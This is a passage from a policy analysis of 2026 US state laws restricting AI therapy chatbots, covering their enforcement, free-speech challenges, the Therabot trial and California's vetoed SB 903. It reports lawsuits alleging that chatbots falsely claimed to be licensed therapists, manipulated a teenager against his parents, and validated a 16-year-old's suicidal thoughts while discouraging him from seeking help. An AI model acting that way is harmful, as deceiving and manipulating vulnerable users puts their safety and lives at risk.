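**Tennessee's** law, Public Chapter 647, is less than a page long. The governor signed it on 1 April, and it took effect on 1 July. It bars anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from telling the public that the system "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional" (quoted in LexBlog, 2026). A company could comply by changing its marketing, as Earkick did. But the law includes a private right of action, which lets private parties sue, so a company that keeps making the claim could face legal action from more parties than it would in Illinois.

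**Rhode Island's** law took effect on 22 June, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). Moen describes it as copying Illinois's structure almost word for word. That is true of the main ban, but the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) differs in several important ways:

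- It defines therapy as services to "diagnose or treat", without Illinois's much broader "improve".
- It allows AI to communicate therapeutically with a patient who consents and has an established relationship with the clinician.
- It makes the clinician responsible for overseeing the patient's use of the system, but not for the vendor's design or the system's outputs.
- It exempts approved research and tools that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared.

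Rhode Island also left out Illinois's exception for physicians, so a psychiatrist licensed to provide therapy counts as a licensed professional. This avoids the conflict in Illinois's act over whether psychiatrists may offer psychotherapy.

Rhode Island's act is weak on enforcement. The state's Executive Office of Health and Human Services may investigate any violation, but the act sets penalties only for breaches of confidentiality. It specifies no fine for a company that breaks the law by offering AI therapy. The office can make rules to carry out the act, though it is doubtful whether it could create a fine that legislators left out.

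**Vermont** enacted a law in June with stronger enforcement. It treats a violation by a company as a breach of the state's Consumer Protection Act, so both the attorney general and private individuals can sue. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) also has an unusually long list of mental-health professionals, including physicians, peer-support providers and even psychotherapists without a licence, so it mainly distinguishes between people and software.

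Vermont's ban covers services provided through "therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions", and a therapeutic decision is a final clinical determination about diagnosis or treatment. The maker of a chatbot that comforts people but never makes such a decision could argue that the ban doesn't cover it. Professionals may use AI tools that comply with federal health-privacy law if they review and approve the care. A state advisory council must recommend by 15 January 2027 whether the rules for professionals need further legislation.

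**Colorado's** law changed substantially before it passed. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, the original bill would have banned anyone except a regulated professional from offering psychotherapy, much as in Illinois. The final *House Bill 26-1195*, which the governor approved on 3 June, has no such ban. It prohibits companies from implying that a licensed professional provides or endorses the AI's output, or that the output is equivalent to a professional's services. They also may not claim that the AI provides psychotherapy, or that users' data has protection comparable to a therapist's confidentiality.

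Colorado's rules cover the chatbot's own replies as well as advertisements. Nevada's law applies to claims that a company "knowingly" causes its chatbot to make, but Colorado's rules don't include that word, so a company whose chatbot unexpectedly claims to be licensed may have a weaker defence there. Colorado is more permissive than Illinois for clinicians, because it allows AI to take part in therapeutic communication if the clinician is interacting with both the AI and the client in real time.

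**Maine's** governor signed its law on 13 April, and it took effect in July. Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* describes a ban on providing, advertising or offering therapy without a licensed professional. Orrick adds that clinicians may use AI only for administrative and supplementary support, and must take full responsibility for it. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists changes to seven sections of the law on professions and one of the law on trade, which fits with rules for both clinicians and companies.

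Nevada's ban on "specifically programmed" systems has had less influence. A bill introduced in the Mississippi Legislature repeats it almost exactly. Tennessee, Rhode Island, Vermont and Colorado adopted neither Nevada's ban nor Utah's system, which permits mental-health chatbots and offers a defence to companies that file a safety policy.

### Why counts of "bans" differ

Published counts of these laws differ because they are based on different criteria. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada and the five states that acted in 2026. Moen counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy, including Utah, which permits AI therapy, but omits Colorado and Maine.

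Colorado's law causes the most confusion. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) reports that the state prohibits AI therapy chatbots. Gretchen Rydin, one of the law's sponsors, told DHInsights that it prohibits "the use of AI to independently provide therapy to a patient". The enacted law prohibits clinicians from using AI this way, but it does not prohibit a company from offering a therapy chatbot directly to the public. The ban in the original bill may explain some of the confusion.

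Five states prohibit companies from supplying AI therapy: Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island, Vermont and Maine. If laws that only restrict companies' claims also count as bans, Tennessee and Colorado bring the total to seven, which matches Ruder's count. But Idaho and Nebraska would then belong on the list too. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Idaho prohibits chatbots from representing themselves as qualified mental-health professionals, and Hooper Lundy describes a similar rule in Nebraska.

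The total could rise, because many states have put rules about professional claims into broader laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists false claims about licensed services among the issues these laws commonly address. Nine of the twelve laws, including Nebraska's, do not take effect until 2027.

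## How strong are the main objections to the laws?

Critics of the 2025 laws object that the bans harm users and clinicians who were not misled, that they limit speech, and that different rules in each state are a burden. Few critics defend chatbots that pose as licensed therapists. All of these objections except the one about speech came up in some form over California's SB 903, a bill modelled on the Illinois act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 903 in September 2026.

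### Bans may push users towards general-purpose chatbots

One objection is that the Illinois law removed a product designed for mental health but left people with general-purpose chatbots. When the company behind Ash blocked its users in Illinois, they could still open ChatGPT and describe the same problems. Makers of apps built for mental health have the most to gain from this objection.

General-purpose chatbots have a larger audience than therapy apps. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Woebot, an app that offered cognitive behavioural therapy through pre-written replies, served about 1.5 million people in total, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), an analysis for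 California legislators. McBain and colleagues (2025) found in a national survey that about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used generative AI for mental-health advice.

These figures show where people go for support, but not whether the bans changed where they go. CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026), which collects the bill's legislative analyses, reports that the Medical Board of California asked for any studies of the Illinois law's effects and doubted that enough time had passed to assess them. Purpose-built apps were also losing ground without a ban, which complicates the argument. Woebot closed its consumer app in 2025, before the Illinois act took effect, because of trouble with federal authorisation and competition from language models such as ChatGPT.

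The harm from switching depends on which product is safer. GPT-4o did better than the therapy bots in the 2025 tests, but Ash was the more cautious product in 2026. The objection was therefore weak when Illinois passed its law, and it is stronger now if Ash's caution also makes its replies better.

Supporters of bans can reply that a state may regulate both kinds of product. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires companion chatbot platforms to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which adds independent child-safety audits for companion chatbots, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains. This answers the objection only in states that have passed such rules, and only if the rules cover the chatbots people switch to.

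### Bans may deny help to people who cannot get a therapist

TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 903 would reduce access to care. The shortage of care is not in dispute. Nearly half of US adults with mental-health needs report barriers such as cost, stigma or a lack of services, according to research that the Assembly committee cites. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, says that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers. A session commonly costs more than $100 without insurance, so the alternative to a cheap app may be no care at all.

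*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a chatbot could help. The trial tested Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College built and trained on therapy dialogues written for the purpose. The 210 participants were US adults who had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot for four weeks and the other 104 to a waiting list.

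After four weeks, average depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. The effect size, which is the gap between the groups in standard deviations, was 0.85 to 0.90 for depression at the four-week and eight-week checks. It was 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating-disorder symptoms. Researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect.

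A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because the people on it know they are getting no treatment. The trial cannot show that Therabot works as well as a therapist, or better than ChatGPT. It also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, the conditions in which Moore and colleagues found some of the worst replies from other chatbots. Throughout the trial, staff read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over a participant's safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice.

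Therabot was a research system, so these findings may not apply to commercial apps. A company might train its model on different conversations, reward it for keeping users engaged, or have nobody reading the messages. The evidence for commercial products is thinner. Woebot reduced depression symptoms in a two-week study of 70 college students, but it used scripts, so it could not improvise a dangerous answer as a language model can. The Assembly committee also reports that therapy chatbots have about half the effect of cognitive behavioural therapy with a human, but its source is a blog called Build MVP Fast, so I would give the comparison little weight.

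The access objection is still valid for a product that has passed a good trial. Illinois would ban such a product even if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it, and the lack of a research exemption may obstruct trials that could distinguish useful chatbots from harmful ones. Rhode Island's exemptions show that a state can fix both problems without allowing untested apps.

### Companies can change the label and keep the conversation

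A company can improve a chatbot's legal position by relabeling it, without changing the advice it gives. Calling it a "wellness" tool already keeps it out of FDA review, and Earkick's switch to "self care" may help in the same way under state law. Companies that already avoid medical claims may not need to change their wording. A legislative analysis on CalMatters' page describes Wysa and Woebot as platforms that address mental-health concerns but make no medical claims.

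A label affects how much people trust what they read. The American Psychological Association warned the Federal Trade Commission in late 2024 that chatbots presented as human can lead people to follow advice from unqualified sources. According to the Assembly committee, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death alleges that a chatbot falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. A second suit concerns a Texas boy with autism whose chatbot companion was a fictional psychologist. When the boy described a conflict with his parents, it allegedly told him that his childhood had been "robbed" from him. A rule against chatbots claiming to be therapists or psychologists would remove one reason to believe them.

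A disclaimer would not have helped Adam Raine, aged 16, if his family's allegations are true. The family alleges that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking their help and gave him extensive advice on methods. The committee's account of the case does not mention ChatGPT claiming to be a therapist, and the danger the family describes came entirely from the conversation.

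This objection is therefore strongest against laws like Tennessee's, which regulate only what a company claims. Illinois and Nevada also prohibit some services whatever the company calls them, although uncertain terms such as "specifically programmed" and "self-help materials" leave room to argue. Such bans are difficult to draft. An early version of SB 903 defined the "use" of AI as administrative and supplementary support, then restricted that use. The Assembly committee noticed that this wording implied a company could hand psychotherapy over to AI without any restriction. Amendments replaced it with a rule that anyone providing psychotherapy may use AI only for those two kinds of support.

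### The bans may restrict protected speech

A therapy chatbot produces only words, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict words. Character.AI's maker argued in the Setzer suit that users had a First Amendment right to receive its chatbots' output. In May 2025 the federal trial judge declined to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech. That ruling does not bind other courts, and no higher court has settled the question.

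Therapists' work also consists largely of speech, yet states may license them and punish malpractice. Courts have usually justified this by reasoning that such rules regulate professional conduct and affect speech only incidentally. A law aimed at what someone says faces a much harder test, called strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and most laws fail.

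In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on 31 March 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who had challenged the state's 2019 ban on conversion therapy for minors. Conversion therapy aims to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Chiles offered only talk therapy. Colorado defended the law as a regulation of health care, and two lower courts upheld it without applying strict scrutiny, as MTSU's *Chiles v. Salazar* recounts. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Court held that a law triggers strict scrutiny if it regulates talk therapy based on the counsellor's viewpoint.

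The ruling was less final than some news reports suggested. The court sent the case back for the lower courts to reconsider Colorado's law as a restriction on speech, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court rules against Colorado in First Amendment dispute* (2026). Mauler and Osorio (2026), in *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar*, welcome the result but stress that the majority called the question "a narrow one" and considered the law only as applied to a therapist's counselling. Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026) reports that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, warned that the decision could undermine states' power to regulate medical care.

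Den Haese, in *The First Amendment in Therapy*, sees significant implications for the regulation of licensed professionals. But the AI laws differ from Colorado's, which told a licensed counsellor which goals to pursue with a client. Illinois, for example, reserves therapy for licensed professionals whatever view the therapy expresses. An AI company would therefore struggle to win on *Chiles* alone. It could still argue that the Illinois ban depends on the content of a conversation, because a chatbot may discuss cooking but not offer words intended to "improve" someone's mental health. The more broadly a court reads "improve", the more ordinary conversation the act restricts and the stronger this argument becomes.

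Rules on how companies describe their chatbots are safer from a free-speech challenge. The First Amendment doesn't protect false or misleading advertising, so Nevada can probably stop a company from calling its chatbot a psychiatrist. Courts also generally let states require businesses to disclose plain facts, which supports Utah's rule that a chatbot must identify itself as AI. The free-speech objection is a serious threat to a broad reading of the Illinois ban, but only a minor one to most of the laws' other provisions.

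### A patchwork of state laws may need a federal replacement

Technology companies and the Trump administration argue that different AI rules in each state make compliance expensive and that national rules should replace them. Companies that sell software to therapists have some reason to complain. Illinois requires written consent before AI transcribes a session, SB 903 would have accepted documented verbal consent, and Nevada has no consent procedure.

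Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws with federal law, known as preemption, have so far failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law to displace the three states' laws. WilmerHale reports that leading AI executives met Trump in late September 2026 and endorsed an approach that favours industry self-regulation over government oversight.

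The FDA is the obvious federal body to set safety standards for AI therapy. In November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss mental-health devices that use generative AI. The agency had not authorised any such device by then, and the panel's advice does not bind it. FDA approval would also cover only products that count as medical devices. If Congress overrode the state laws today, a "wellness" chatbot could face neither a state ban nor a federal safety review.

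The lack of a federal standard is the best answer to the objection that state laws create a patchwork of rules. Inconsistent rules do impose costs, and a federal standard for testing therapy chatbots would be better than fifty state versions. But preempting the state laws without setting a federal standard would leave nothing in their place. States also have a stronger claim to regulate here than in most areas of AI policy, because they have long decided who may practise a profession.

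### How California weighed the arguments

*As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) reports that Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 903, wanted to let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy. The bill barred companies from advertising psychotherapy delivered by companion chatbots. It also barred AI from making therapeutic decisions, screening patients or detecting emotions unless a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result. An earlier version included civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as in Illinois, according to Padilla's office. The later text left enforcement to the professional licensing boards and other existing agencies.

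The California Psychological Association, the state's marriage and family therapists, a behavioural-health association and the National Union of Healthcare Workers sponsored the bill. They argued that AI lacks clinical judgement and accountability and cannot reliably recognise a crisis. As in Illinois and Nevada, the professions that stood to gain from the bill were among its main advocates. The Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses many of the state's therapists, offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it, according to its *Bill Analysis* (2026).

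Opponents included much of organised medicine as well as the technology industry. The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association argued that the main ban was redundant because licensing law already prohibits psychotherapy by AI. Pennsylvania relies on a similar reading of its own law in its suit against Character.AI, but until a court accepts that reading, a specific ban offers more certainty. The associations also objected that the bill would restrict screening and scheduling tools that direct patients to the right care.

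Teladoc Health, a telemedicine company, pointed out that such screening systems had been in use for years. It added that SB 903 might contradict SB 243, because a chatbot cannot respond to suicidal thoughts without detecting a mental state. This is also the best detailed criticism of the Illinois act, which contains the same ban on detecting emotions. The July amendments to SB 903 allowed detection with a professional's approval, but a person in crisis at night may not be able to wait for it.

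ATA Action, a telehealth lobby group, complained that amendments had removed an exception for FDA-approved products. The version of the bill before the Assembly committee in July had two such exceptions, a limited one for chatbots that communicate directly with patients and a blanket one that made the limit pointless. The committee's amendments deleted the blanket exception.

California's legislature passed SB 903 with final votes of 74–1 in the Assembly and 40–0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he objected in his veto message that the restrictions were too broad, citing the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening decisions as an example. He invited further work on protecting professional judgement without the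 full set of requirements.

Those reasons match the hospitals' and Teladoc's complaints about clinical tools. They are a much weaker argument for selling AI therapists to the public. Newsom also gave SB 903's supporters part of what they wanted through other bills. AB 1979, signed in the same session, prohibits AI from independently performing functions reserved for licensed clinicians and extends medical confidentiality rules to healthcare chatbots. A 2025 law, AB 489, already prohibited AI products from implying that a licensed professional provides their advice. Newsom did not oppose AI regulation in general. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for.

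The veto shows a recurring worry that chatbot bills are too broad. When Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a 2025 bill on children's use of chatbots, he warned that its restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors. A narrower SB 903 that banned AI therapists but left routine screening alone would avoid the specific objection in his 2026 message.

### Utah as the alternative

Utah's law avoids several of these problems by regulating mental-health chatbots without prohibiting them. People who cannot find a therapist can still use an app, and companies have less reason to withdraw their apps and leave users with ChatGPT. It is also harder for a company to avoid the law by relabelling its chatbot, because the definition includes what a reasonable person would believe the chatbot can do. However, Utah's disclosure and advertising rules still add to the patchwork of state laws that a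 national company must follow.

The main weakness of Utah's law is that it lets companies sell chatbots without proving they are safe. Companies have to test their products only if they want to use the optional affirmative defence. Therabot's researchers measured users' symptoms against those of a comparison group and monitored the chatbot for dangerous replies, but Utah requires neither before a product goes on sale.

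Legislators could make the safety policy and testing compulsory, which would protect users more than a disclosure does and still allow chatbots that work. The state would then have to judge whether a company's tests were good enough, which would require a clearer standard than "no greater risk".
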